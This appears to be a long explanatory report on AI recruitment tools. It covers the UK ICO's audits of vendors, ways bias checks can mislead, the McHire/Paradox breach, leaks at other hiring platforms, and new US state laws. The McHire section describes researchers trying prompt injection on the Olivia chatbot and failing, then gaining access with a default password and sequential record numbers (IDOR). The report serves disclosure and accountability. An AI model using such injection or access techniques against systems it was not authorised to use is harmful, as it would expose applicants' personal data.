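Even random errors can make a biased tool look fair. Imagine that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the tool selects 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black ones. The true impact ratio is 0.7. Now suppose the vendor guesses ethnicity from names and puts one person in five from each group into the other group:

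| Guessed group | Who is in it | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 white, 200 Black | 400 + 70 | 47% |
| Black | 800 Black, 200 white | 280 + 100 | 38% |

The ratio is now 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The errors have mixed the two groups, which makes their rates look more alike. A vendor could correct for this if it knew its error rate, but to find that rate it would need to ask at least some applicants for their ethnicity. Real errors may also not be random, since people whose names are unusual for their group could differ from the rest of the group in other ways.

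Guessing also works only for broad categories such as "Asian". If a tool favoured Indian applicants and penalised Bangladeshi ones, the two effects could cancel out. The vendors could guess only gender, ethnicity and age, so this kind of monitoring does not cover disability.

Under UK law, a deliberate guess about someone's ethnicity is still special category data, which covers especially sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. A company needs an additional legal justification to use such data, and some vendors had not identified one. Others argued that people had made the information public on social media, but could not explain how this applied to something the vendor had inferred.

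The ICO recommends an optional survey after the assessment. New York's audits include a large number of applicants of unknown race, which shows that some people will not answer. One vendor of game-based assessments sensibly put those who did not answer into a separate dataset and used it to check the tool again.

### Who is responsible for an applicant's data

UK data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which uses the data only on the controller's instructions. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data and must inform the people concerned. A company can be both. A vendor that scores a retailer's applicants on the retailer's instructions is a processor, but if it also uses their applications to improve a model that it sells to all its customers, it is the controller for that second use.

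Most of the vendors trained a single model on data from all their customers' candidates, and many could not show that this use was compatible with the reason for collecting the data. Several had wrongly described themselves as only processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to the employers. One sourcing vendor's contracts listed the employer as the controller, even though the vendor had built its database before it had any clients. The ICO pointed out that an employer could not have controlled that earlier work.

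Applicants could end up being told nothing about how their data was used. One vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's. The contracts did not settle which company had to inform them.

In the United States, Workday's contracts helped it avoid handing over applicants' records, because they gave customers ownership of the data. In the UK, a contract cannot turn a controller into a processor, because that status depends on who makes the decisions in practice. But applicants and employers are unlikely to know how a vendor uses the data unless someone can inspect the vendor. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, says more generally that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use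 their systems.

Some vendors avoided the problem by giving each employer its own version of the model, trained only on data from that employer's candidates. This gives the employer real control, though a small employer may have too few candidates to train a good model.

### What the auditors found on accuracy and security

Vendors had usually tested their tools' accuracy before launch, and most repeated the tests at least periodically. But they set their own minimum standards, and some used data points that correlated only slightly with the expected results. One vendor had done no formal accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random".

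The ICO was fairly lenient in this case because the tool gave only indicative grades, which trained recruiters could correct. The ICO wrote that if the software made decisions by itself, being better than random would usually not be enough to comply with the law.

Because the auditors relied on vendors' documents and staff, they could miss a fault that the vendor had never tested for. Privacy International, which did run the tools, found that two platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, scored identical CVs inconsistently. Both also tended to score generic CVs written by ChatGPT higher than CVs written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

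The findings on security were mostly favourable. Vendors generally encrypted applicants' data, monitored their systems for attacks, had code changes independently reviewed and restricted which staff could see personal information. One paid an outside company for 20 to 25 security assessments a year. The weaknesses were mainly in managing access. It was sometimes unclear whether employees lost their old permissions when they changed roles, and some vendors recorded who had opened or deleted data but did not properly review the records.

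Again, this was a review of the vendors' controls, and the ICO does not describe any attempt by its auditors to break into the systems. It advised vendors to get annual outside assessments against standards such as ISO and SOC.

### What happened to the vendors

The ICO does not appear to have fined any of the vendors, although it described several of their practices as unlikely to be lawful. It later checked on the vendors with the most serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. This does not establish that they finished, and the ICO has not published what each vendor changed.

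Voluntary audits have some advantages. A vendor that does not expect a fine has less reason to hide its design documents, and the vendors gave the audits average scores of at least 9 out of 10 for usefulness. But an employer reading the report cannot tell whether its supplier kept profiles indefinitely, and the people profiled don't know which companies to complain to. The ICO could have kept the audits voluntary and still published the names of vendors that had not fixed serious problems by a deadline.

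### Rejections with a click

The ICO next spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The employers also took part voluntarily, and the ICO states that this work was not an audit or investigation.

The vendors in the earlier audits had designed their tools to support human decisions, and most of the employers believed they were using such tools that way. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably letting the software decide. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter on this problem, describes a tool that marked each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considered those rejections to be the software's decisions, even though a person had clicked the button. Green candidates in the same hiring round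 could still get a real human decision.

Employers have a strong incentive to work like this. The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a manager spent two minutes on each application, reading them all would take 333 hours. The chapter also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. These figures make the ICO's leniency about the untested tool look less justified, because managers may be rejecting people on the basis of grades that are meant to be only indicative.

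In *Key findings*, the ICO reports that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague and that many employers had not fully checked whether their results were biased, though a few did so regularly. In *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, it reports that most of the tools now had an optional question about demographics. This is encouraging, but these may not be the tools the ICO audited earlier, so this finding does not show that the earlier vendors stopped guessing candidates' demographics.

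The ICO does not count every automatic rejection as an automated decision. If an applicant answers "no" when asked whether she has the right to work in the UK, the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating her, so in the ICO's view it has not made a "decision". This distinction is convenient for employers with simple requirements, but it is awkward because, by the same reasoning, iTutorGroup's age limit might not have been a decision either, though equality law would still have applied to it.

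The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), published by the ICO, reports that all of them committed to acting on its recommendations, but the ICO did not name them.

### How the law changed in 2026

While the ICO was talking to employers, the UK was relaxing its rules on automated decisions. Under the old rules, a company could make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this restriction for most decisions, and the relevant section came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A similar restriction still applies to decisions based even partly on special category data, and would cover a score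 that used an applicant's guessed ethnicity.

In exchange, the company must give anyone subject to a significant automated decision information about it, and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO describing this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

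Applicants have lost some protection on paper, but the old restriction may not have stopped many employers, because most of those the ICO spoke to did not think they were making automated decisions. The new protections have the same weakness, because they depend on employers recognising that their decisions are automated. If the employer in the red, amber and green example believes that its manager's click counts as human involvement, it will not tell the red candidates that they can ask for a review. New York's law also lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers them.

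The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO says employers must either give every candidate meaningful human consideration at each stage or provide the protections. However, ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval. The new rules on automated decisions do not require anyone to calculate selection rates or publish an audit.

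The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed in May 2026, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the final version as forthcoming. Regulations also require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). For the code, the ICO asked companies for evidence on AI agents, including who counts as the controller when an agent acts (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

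## The McHire security failure at Paradox.ai

The ICO's auditors found recruitment vendors' security mostly sound, but they reviewed the vendors' controls and did not try to break in. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, broke into McHire, the hiring platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. After a few hours they could open records numbered up to about 64 million. McHire's vendor, Paradox.ai, had passed two well-known security audits, and specialists tested its systems every year. An outside auditor had checked Paradox's tools for bias, most recently ten weeks before the break-in.

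### A guessed password and a changed number

Carroll and Curry describe what they did in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's website, ian.sh. They became curious about McHire after people on Reddit complained that its chatbot, Olivia, gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job at their local McDonald's. Olivia asked for their contact details and the shifts they could work, then sent them to a personality test, where they had to mark phrases such as "enjoys overtime" as "Me" or "Not Me". Their application then seemed to be waiting for a person to review it.

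They first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, typing instructions intended to make it ignore the ones its developer gave it. The attempt failed, apparently because Olivia could only pick from preset replies. One short attempt does not prove that the chatbot was secure, but the weaknesses they later found were in the ordinary software around it.

Carroll and Curry next found the page where restaurant owners log in. It directed McDonald's users to single sign-on, a central login that a company can protect with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. But a smaller link for "Paradox team members" accepted a username and password. They entered 123456 for both, and it worked. Paradox said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that this was a test account nobody had logged into since 2019. The company had raised its password standards after creating the account but had never changed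 this password.

The password made the researchers administrators of a test restaurant whose only staff were Paradox employees, so it did not by itself expose any real applicants. The researchers then applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and watched what their browser sent to the server when they opened the application. The request contained a record number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server sent back the details of someone who had applied to a real McDonald's.

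Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. McHire's server checked that a user had logged in, but not whether the record belonged to that user's restaurant. Because the record numbers ran in sequence, an intruder didn't have to guess them. A program that requested 100 records a second could have gone through all 64 million in about a week, if Paradox had not noticed the traffic. Long random numbers would have slowed an intruder down, but the proper fix is for the server to check on every request whether the user may see that record.

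Each record could include the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address, everything they had entered in forms and every change in the status of their application. It also contained a token, a string of characters that keeps a browser logged in. Anyone who copied the token could log in to McHire as that applicant and read the original chat.

The record numbers were a more serious problem than the password, though many accounts of the incident concentrate on the password. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025), for example, blames it for the compromise of the entire system. But according to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the record numbers in the same way. Even with a strong password on the test account, the manager of one restaurant could still have read the records of people who had applied to any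 other restaurant.

### How many people were affected

The 64 million figure comes from the record number that the researchers' test application received. It reasonably estimates the number of records, but not the number of people, since one person may have applied several times and some numbers may never have been used. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, in *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data of millions*, more cautiously gives the total as "up to 64 million".

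Paradox reports that the researchers downloaded seven records. Five contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), and two contained no personal information. Paradox also says that most records in the system had no personal information and were not tied to a candidate. Seven records are too few to test that claim. If slightly under half of all records contained personal information, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time. The sample was also probably not random, because the researchers started from the newest number and worked down. If only a tenth of the records contained personal information, that would still be 6.4 million records.

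Paradox objected that the researchers had access to chats, "NOT job applications". The distinction matters for Social Security numbers, which the system kept in separate fields that stayed protected. But people applied to McDonald's by chatting with Olivia, and the records included their answers to forms, so most applicants would probably not see much difference.

Nobody is known to have stolen the data. Paradox says its records show that only the two researchers used the test account, and that nobody else viewed candidates' information because of the incident. The second claim is harder to accept, because the test account's logs cannot show whether someone with a genuine restaurant account had also changed the record numbers, and Paradox has not explained how it ruled that out. AI Magazine (2025) goes too far, however, in saying that the breach handed criminals a ready-made database of targets.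 Criminals could have obtained one, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Reporting the flaw

Carroll and Curry wanted to tell Paradox immediately but could not find anyone to tell. Paradox had a security page that listed its certifications and assured customers that they could "rest assured", without a contact for reporting a problem. The researchers ended up emailing people at random. Their timeline, in US Eastern time, is as follows:

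- 30 June, 5:46 p.m.: they report the flaw to Paradox and McDonald's.
- 6:24 p.m.: McDonald's confirms that it has received the report and asks for technical details.
- 7:31 p.m.: the password stops working.
- 1 July, 9:44 p.m.: the researchers ask for an update.
- 10:18 p.m.: Paradox confirms that it has fixed both problems.

The password stopped working less than two hours after the report, and the researchers received confirmation of a full fix after about 28 and a half hours. Paradox says it fixed everything within a few hours, which may also be true, since it could have repaired the server before it replied. Either way, it acted quickly once the report reached the right people.

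Paradox thanked the researchers and promised a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws, and an address for security reports. Its chief legal officer, Stephanie King, said "We own this", according to AI Magazine.

### Passwords stolen from employees

Paradox described the test account as an isolated oversight. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, then reported that malware had stolen passwords from two Paradox employees in Vietnam, one at the end of 2024 and the other in June 2025. These thefts were unrelated to the McHire flaw, but they make it harder to believe that the oversight was isolated.

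The June theft was more serious. The malware copied hundreds of passwords from a developer's personal device, and many of them were weak or nearly identical. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts belonging to Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. There are only ten million seven-digit numbers, so a program could find the right one in a stolen password database almost instantly. Reuse was probably the greater danger here, because malware copies a strong password as easily as a weak one, and one stolen password could have opened four customers' accounts.

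Paradox told Krebs on Security that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's password for the single sign-on system. The password ended in 202506, which suggests he set it in June 2025. The malware also took a login cookie that was due to expire in December 2025. A thief can sometimes use such a cookie to bypass multi-factor authentication, although a company can cancel it early. Someone had apparently offered remote access to the developer's computer for sale. Krebs did not report that anyone had used the stolen passwords to reach applicants' data.

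The single sign-on requirement evidently had exceptions as well. Five years after Paradox introduced it, Carroll and Curry logged in to the test account with only a password.

### What the security certifications covered

In February 2019, Paradox (2019) announced that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. These are the certifications employers most often see when they buy software, and ORCAA relied on the same two when it accepted HireVue's assurances about security.

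ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The auditor checks whether the company has identified its risks, chosen measures to deal with them, made people responsible and checked its own work. A company can do all this reasonably well and still have one bad password. The standard requires it to control access, but certification does not mean an auditor has tried every login.

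A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the procedures and technical measures that are supposed to keep a system safe. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company writes the description of the system that the accountant examines. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to Paradox's announcement, its report covered all five.

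Few SOC 2 reports are public, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report on the design of a single named platform's security controls as of 1 August 2025. If a company with such a report also ran an old test system that was not in the description, the auditor would have no reason to look at it. Job applicants normally see only the logo. A buyer could notice the omission only by reading the description, and would often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Paradigm's *Trust Center*, for instance, offers the company's SOC 2 report on that condition, along with a public version.

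Even if an account is in scope, an auditor can easily miss it, because auditors check samples. If a vendor has 2,000 accounts and the auditor picks 40 at random to see whether their passwords meet the company's standard, each account has a 2% chance of being picked. Over six yearly audits, the chance of it being picked at least once is about 11%. If the vendor draws up its list of accounts from its current staff and customers, a forgotten test account will not be on the list and cannot be picked.

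When Krebs asked how Paradox had passed its audits, the company replied that in 2019 its contractors had not had to meet its internal security standards, and that this had since changed. The reply shows how a company can meet a standard while people not bound by its normal rules work on its products. But Paradox has not said that a contractor created the test account. The account is known only to have been last used in 2019, so it may not have existed when the auditors did their work. The 2019 gap also does not explain why nobody closed the account in the following six years. Paradox could have found it by searching for accounts that had been idle for a year, which takes a few minutes and no outside help.

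### Why the penetration tests missed it

Penetration tests should have had a better chance of finding the flaw. The company hires specialists to attack its systems, usually for a few days or weeks and within limits it sets. Paradox acknowledges that none of its tests found the flaw. It has not published the reports, so the reason is unknown, but a test can miss a flaw in several ordinary ways.

The company may have asked the testers to attack only the public parts of the site, where Carroll and Curry also found no way in. The flaw was behind the login, so testers would have had to guess 123456 or get an account from Paradox. They would then have had to request another restaurant's record. The usual method is to set up two accounts, note the record numbers that one can see, and request those numbers from the other. If the testers had only one restaurant's account and used it as a manager would,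 everything would have appeared to work.

Automated scanners have particular trouble detecting this kind of flaw. Onrec's *Protect Recruitment Platforms with Automated Web Application Security Testing* (2026) warns that a recruitment platform can pass a routine scan and still expose another candidate's résumé. McHire's server returned the wrong person's record without crashing or showing an error. A scanner would have recorded a normal reply to a normal request, unless someone had configured it with rules for which restaurant could see which applicants. The article promotes a more advanced form of automated testing, so its criticism of basic scans is not impartial, but it is correct on this point.

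None of this fully excuses the tests. IDOR is one of the best-known flaws in web software, and two people found this one in a few hours without the company's help. An employer can ask for the summary of a penetration test to judge how useful the test was. ioki, a transport software company, offers a summary on request that includes the scope, method and main findings. If the scope leaves out the pages behind the login, the employer learns little from the test about the security of applicants' records.

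### Whether the bias audits covered McHire

Holistic AI, whose researchers had criticised New York's median test, audited Paradox's tools for bias in 2023 and 2024. Gerchick and colleagues include both audits in their collection and note that the second combined newer data with older data. *A purposeful, thoughtful approach to ethical AI*, a page on McHire's website, gives 21 April 2025 as the completion date of a third audit, ten weeks before Carroll and Curry reported the flaw.

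The page does not clearly show that McHire had passed a bias audit. It is Paradox's general ethics statement, hosted at a McHire address, and it does not mention McDonald's applicants. It describes independent audits of "our technology" without naming the products that Holistic AI examined, so it is unclear whether the April audit covered Olivia and the personality test. Even if it covered both, its data may not have included any McDonald's applicants. New York lets auditors pool data from many customers, and there seems to be no public list of the customers included in this audit.

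In *An Executive Order recently followed NYC's regulation of the use of AI* (2023), Paradox executive Adam Godson wrote that most of New York City's law did not apply to the company because "we actually don't do decisions". This fairly describes a chatbot that arranges interviews, but it is less convincing for a personality test. If an employer gave the test result more weight than any other factor, the law would cover the test, whatever Paradox intended.

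Which groups a bias audit covers matters for fairness but not for the security failure. Holistic AI's published audit of a similar recruiting chatbot, *Summary of Results for Sense's Chatbot* (2024), lists two protected attributes, ethnicity and gender. An auditor compares groups' results using a table of applicants and outcomes. That table would not show whether a stranger could read it, so McHire could have had an impact ratio of 1 for every group on the day Carroll and Curry logged in.

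The McHire page promises AI that is "robust, secure and safe" and describes the bias audit a few paragraphs later, so a restaurant owner could easily assume that the auditor had examined security as well as bias.

Paradox's own web page on responsible AI does not describe the April audit and refers readers to Workday for information about bias evaluations. It also states that neither Paradox nor its affiliates provide Traitify, the product behind McHire's personality test.

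### Workday buys Paradox

Workday, the defendant in the Mobley lawsuit, announced on 21 August that it had agreed to buy Paradox (Workday, 2025), just over seven weeks after the researchers' report. It completed the purchase on 1 October. Workday now sells Paradox's software as a "candidate experience agent", alongside HiredScore, whose features are part of the dispute in Mobley.

The announcement emphasised speed. Chipotle's head of human resources said that Paradox had cut the restaurant chain's hiring time by 75%, from 12 days to 4, though that is actually a 67% reduction. The security failure evidently did not stop the sale. UNLEASH's *Workday goes deeper into AI and recruiting with acquisition of Paradox* notes that the companies did not disclose the price, so we cannot tell whether the failure affected it.

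No lawsuit or regulator's case over the McHire flaw appears to have become public, most likely because nobody has shown that anyone except the researchers took the data. An applicant who sued would have to explain how the exposure of her record had harmed her when no stranger was known to have read it.

### Other hiring platforms

McHire was not an isolated case. Around 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a series of hiring companies that had left files in online storage that anyone could open without a password:

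- TalentHook, which makes applicant tracking software, exposed almost 26 million files, mostly résumés (ITPro's *26 million CVs were exposed* reports that the storage was misconfigured).
- HireClick, a platform for small and medium-sized businesses, exposed more than 5.7 million, according to Teiss' *HireClick data leak exposes over 5.7 million job applicants*.
- Foh&Boh, whose clients include KFC, exposed 5.4 million. SC Media's *Millions of job applicant records exposed by Foh&Boh* reports that Cybernews found the problem in September and that the files stayed open until early January.
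- LiveCareer, a job search and résumé-writing service, exposed 5.1 million files from 2016 to 2025, according to Teiss' *Data breach exposes over 5 million resumes on popular job platform LiveCareer*.
- Xobin, a recruitment platform that focuses on AI, exposed the files of more than 500,000 applicants for at least three months. Some were scans of passports, as TechRadar's *AI-focused recruitment platform exposes half a million job seekers* reports.

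These mistakes were even simpler than the ones at Paradox, since nobody needed to guess a password or change a number. The five cases don't show how common such leaks are, because they all come from one group that looks for open storage, and nobody has counted the platforms it checked and found secure. Most of the figures are for files rather than people, and one person may have several files.

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 was worse because criminals apparently did take the data. Mercor uses AI to find and assess skilled workers, and every candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models, Mercor said in a notice quoted in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The hacking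 group Lapsus$ claimed to be selling four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor Data Breach*.

By 23 April, people had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that, according to the lawsuits, the stolen material included recordings of job interviews and facial biometric data. Courts have not ruled on these claims, but if they are true, the harm could last longer than the harm from leaked phone numbers, because applicants cannot change their faces. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. The contrast with Paradox supports the idea that evidence of theft leads to lawsuits more than the number of exposed records does.

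Two smaller cases came to light in the autumn of 2026. In France, a cyberattack reportedly exposed candidates' files at Flatchr, whose software companies use to receive and sort applications. In *Flatchr : des données de candidats exposées après une cyberattaque*, Baros (2026) warns that victims may hear from fake recruiters who know a lot about their careers. Separately, a job seeker found the names of 102 candidates and a recruiting firm's internal notes in the firm's public job adverts. In *133 Job Postings, 102 Candidates, and One Big AI Blind Spot*, O'Malior (2026) blames the firm's use of AI without safeguards. That may be right, but someone could also have carelessly pasted the notes into the adverts. The Daily Dot brought the story to a wider audience in *TikToker Uncovers Candidate Names in Recruiting Job Listings* (2026).

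The closest parallel to McHire is an earlier incident in which outsiders got into the systems of Chattr, another chatbot that fast-food restaurants use for hiring. One of them, who uses the name MrBruh, had written a program to find companies with .ai web addresses that had left their database credentials exposed, according to 404 Media. As at Paradox, the weakness was in the database behind the chatbot. But 404 Media's *Hackers Break into AI Hiring Chatbot* reports that the intruders also appeared able to accept or reject individual applicants, not just read their records. A person with that access could have changed who got an interview, and a later bias audit would have counted those changes as the software's results.

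## What newer laws require in Colorado, California, Illinois and the European Union

New York's bias audit law did not require anyone to check whether strangers could read applicants' records on McHire. Newer rules elsewhere cover more kinds of failure, but most rely on notices, records and lawsuits, and few require tests. As of December 2026, Illinois's law and California's civil-rights rules are in force. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's requirements for recruitment software follow on 2 December 2027.

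### How Colorado dropped its testing requirements

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive US law against discrimination by AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Law's Bias Audit Requirements with Transparency Framework* (2026). The law would have required bias audits, impact assessments and extensive disclosures from February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, National Law Review reports, and they argued for two years about how to change it. They also postponed its start to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

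The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April after a legal challenge. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports instead that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it over the summer, though both accounts may be correct.

On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as decidedly narrower. It has no risk-management programmes, no impact assessments and no duty of reasonable care. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not require anyone to test a tool for bias, accuracy or security. It gives applicants information and a chance to object:

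- Before using a tool, the employer must tell applicants about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and how to request the tool's name, version and developer and the sources of its data.
- If the applicant asks, the employer must explain how to obtain and correct her data, and offer a review by a person "to the extent commercially reasonable".

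The woman whose file wrongly left out two years at a hospital could use these rights to find and correct the error. She could not demand a new score, because the law excludes scores and predictions from correction, but the reviewer would have to look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the software's output. The main weakness of Colorado's law is that she may learn about the error a month after the rejection, when someone else has the job. The federal credit-report law, if it applied, would give her a copy of the report before the rejection.

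Vendors must tell employers about a tool's known limitations and any major updates. Vendors and employers must both keep records for three years. Those records may include the version of the tool, which could help an investigator reconstruct an old score.

Colorado's law applies to employers of any size if a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. New York's law probably would not cover a retailer that gave a match score a third of the weight in a decision, but Colorado's would. However, Colorado excludes "search" from the decisions it regulates, and vendors of sourcing tools may argue that a recruiter looking through a database of candidates is only searching. Some of the most serious problems the UK's data regulator found were in sourcing tools.

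Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take one person two days a week. This would not pay for many inspections. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time.

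Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Under the new law, both vendors and employers may be liable, and courts must divide the fault between them. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This is a gain for applicants because Workday has spent years disputing whether federal law applies to vendors. Applicants would still have to find the evidence.

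Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the rewrite as part of a wider move among states, including Connecticut, away from required bias audits.

### The argument over Colorado's detailed rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office filed a first draft on 11 August and took comments until late October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. No final version appears to be public yet.

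The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make rejection notices much more informative. An employer would have to give the main reasons for a rejection, disclose any score that was one of them, and identify the data behind the score. It could not give its "internal standards or policies" as the reason. If the software had inferred an applicant's social class from her past jobs and address, the employer would have to tell her in the notice.

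Businesses object most to the threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, calls the law's language broad and its threshold much lower than California's. An October revision tried to clarify the threshold. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the revision presumes that a tool's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw, who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that this confuses correlation with causation.

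He has a point. Suppose a tool gives low scores to 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter who sees the scores but ignores them also rejects 900. If the rejections are unrelated to the scores, about 810 of the rejected applicants will have low scores by chance. The presumption would apply to 90% of the rejections, even though the tool influenced none of them.

But an employer can rebut the presumption, for example with records showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Only the employer has those records. New York's law requires no such evidence. An earlier version of the presumption was similarly broad, and Fisher Phillips (2026) advised employers to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

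The Chamber also wants to exclude fixed rules that a person has set, such as cut-offs. That would exempt a filter like iTutorGroup's alleged age limit from the notice requirements, though age discrimination would remain illegal. And it wants to let employers name only categories of data sources, because tracing every source through several vendors may be impossible. This would save work, but an applicant who was told only "public records" would not know which website had incorrect information about her career.

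Crenshaw complains that the state has published no cost estimate and that final rules will arrive just before they take effect. The attorney general responds that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months. More time for the detailed rules would be reasonable, but the cost of human review may be modest. If an employer rejected 9,900 people, 2% of them asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 33 hours in total.

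Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, the privacy group that complained about HireVue in 2019, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let employers and other users of these tools keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

### Illinois: liability without a test

Illinois took a simpler approach, adding a few paragraphs to its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since 1 January 2026. The Act now prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring or several other employment decisions, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The statute refers to notice to "an employee", which leaves some doubt about whether employers must notify applicants.

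The Act protects people over 40 and disabled people, two groups that New York's audits don't have to cover. It applies no matter how much weight the employer gives the AI, so adding an interview does not exempt an employer. But its definition of AI covers only a system that "infers" how to produce its output. A simple age filter would probably not qualify, and would have to be challenged under ordinary discrimination law.

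House Bill 3773 does not require testing, so there may be no results to examine. Applicants can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which can investigate and demand records, and they can eventually sue. This state process matters more now that the federal EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact charges, but the department still depends on applicants to complain.

### California's civil-rights rules: testing as evidence

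New employment discrimination rules from California's Civil Rights Council took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five employees and to any software that makes or "facilitates" a hiring decision. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf counts as the employer's agent. Under the rules, a tool that measures reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and some games and puzzles may amount to an illegal medical inquiry.

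Employers must keep such a tool's input and output data for four years, the period state law already set for applications and personnel records. This makes a plaintiff who reaches the right employer more likely to find records, but it does not solve the problem in *Mobley*, where the records existed but belonged to hundreds of different employers.

The Council does not require bias testing, but its rules make testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. Courts may consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the tests, their results and how the employer responded. If a 58-year-old applicant sues an employer that last tested its software three years ago, and only for race and sex bias, the test would help the employer very little. An employer that had found a low ratio for older applicants and changed the tool would be in a better position than one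 that had done nothing about it.

This gives companies a reason to test properly and to show the results. An employer that wants credit for its tests will have to give up the secrecy that protected Workday's. The outcome is less clear if a company tests and then claims privilege, because California law generally forbids courts to draw conclusions from a privilege claim. The public sees the results only if they come out in court. Applicants can sue, and so can the state's Civil Rights Department, which received the ACLU's complaint about the Emotify test.

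### California's privacy rules: opt-outs, risk assessments and security audits

The California Privacy Protection Agency has a separate set of rules for larger companies. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply to a company that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles personal information on at least 100,000 people or households a year, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

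From 1 January 2027, these companies must tell applicants in advance about software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Applicants can then ask how the software processed their information and what it produced. Human involvement exempts a tool from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who glances at candidates marked red and rejects them would not meet these conditions. A recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 1,000 applications would not meet them for at least the other 960.

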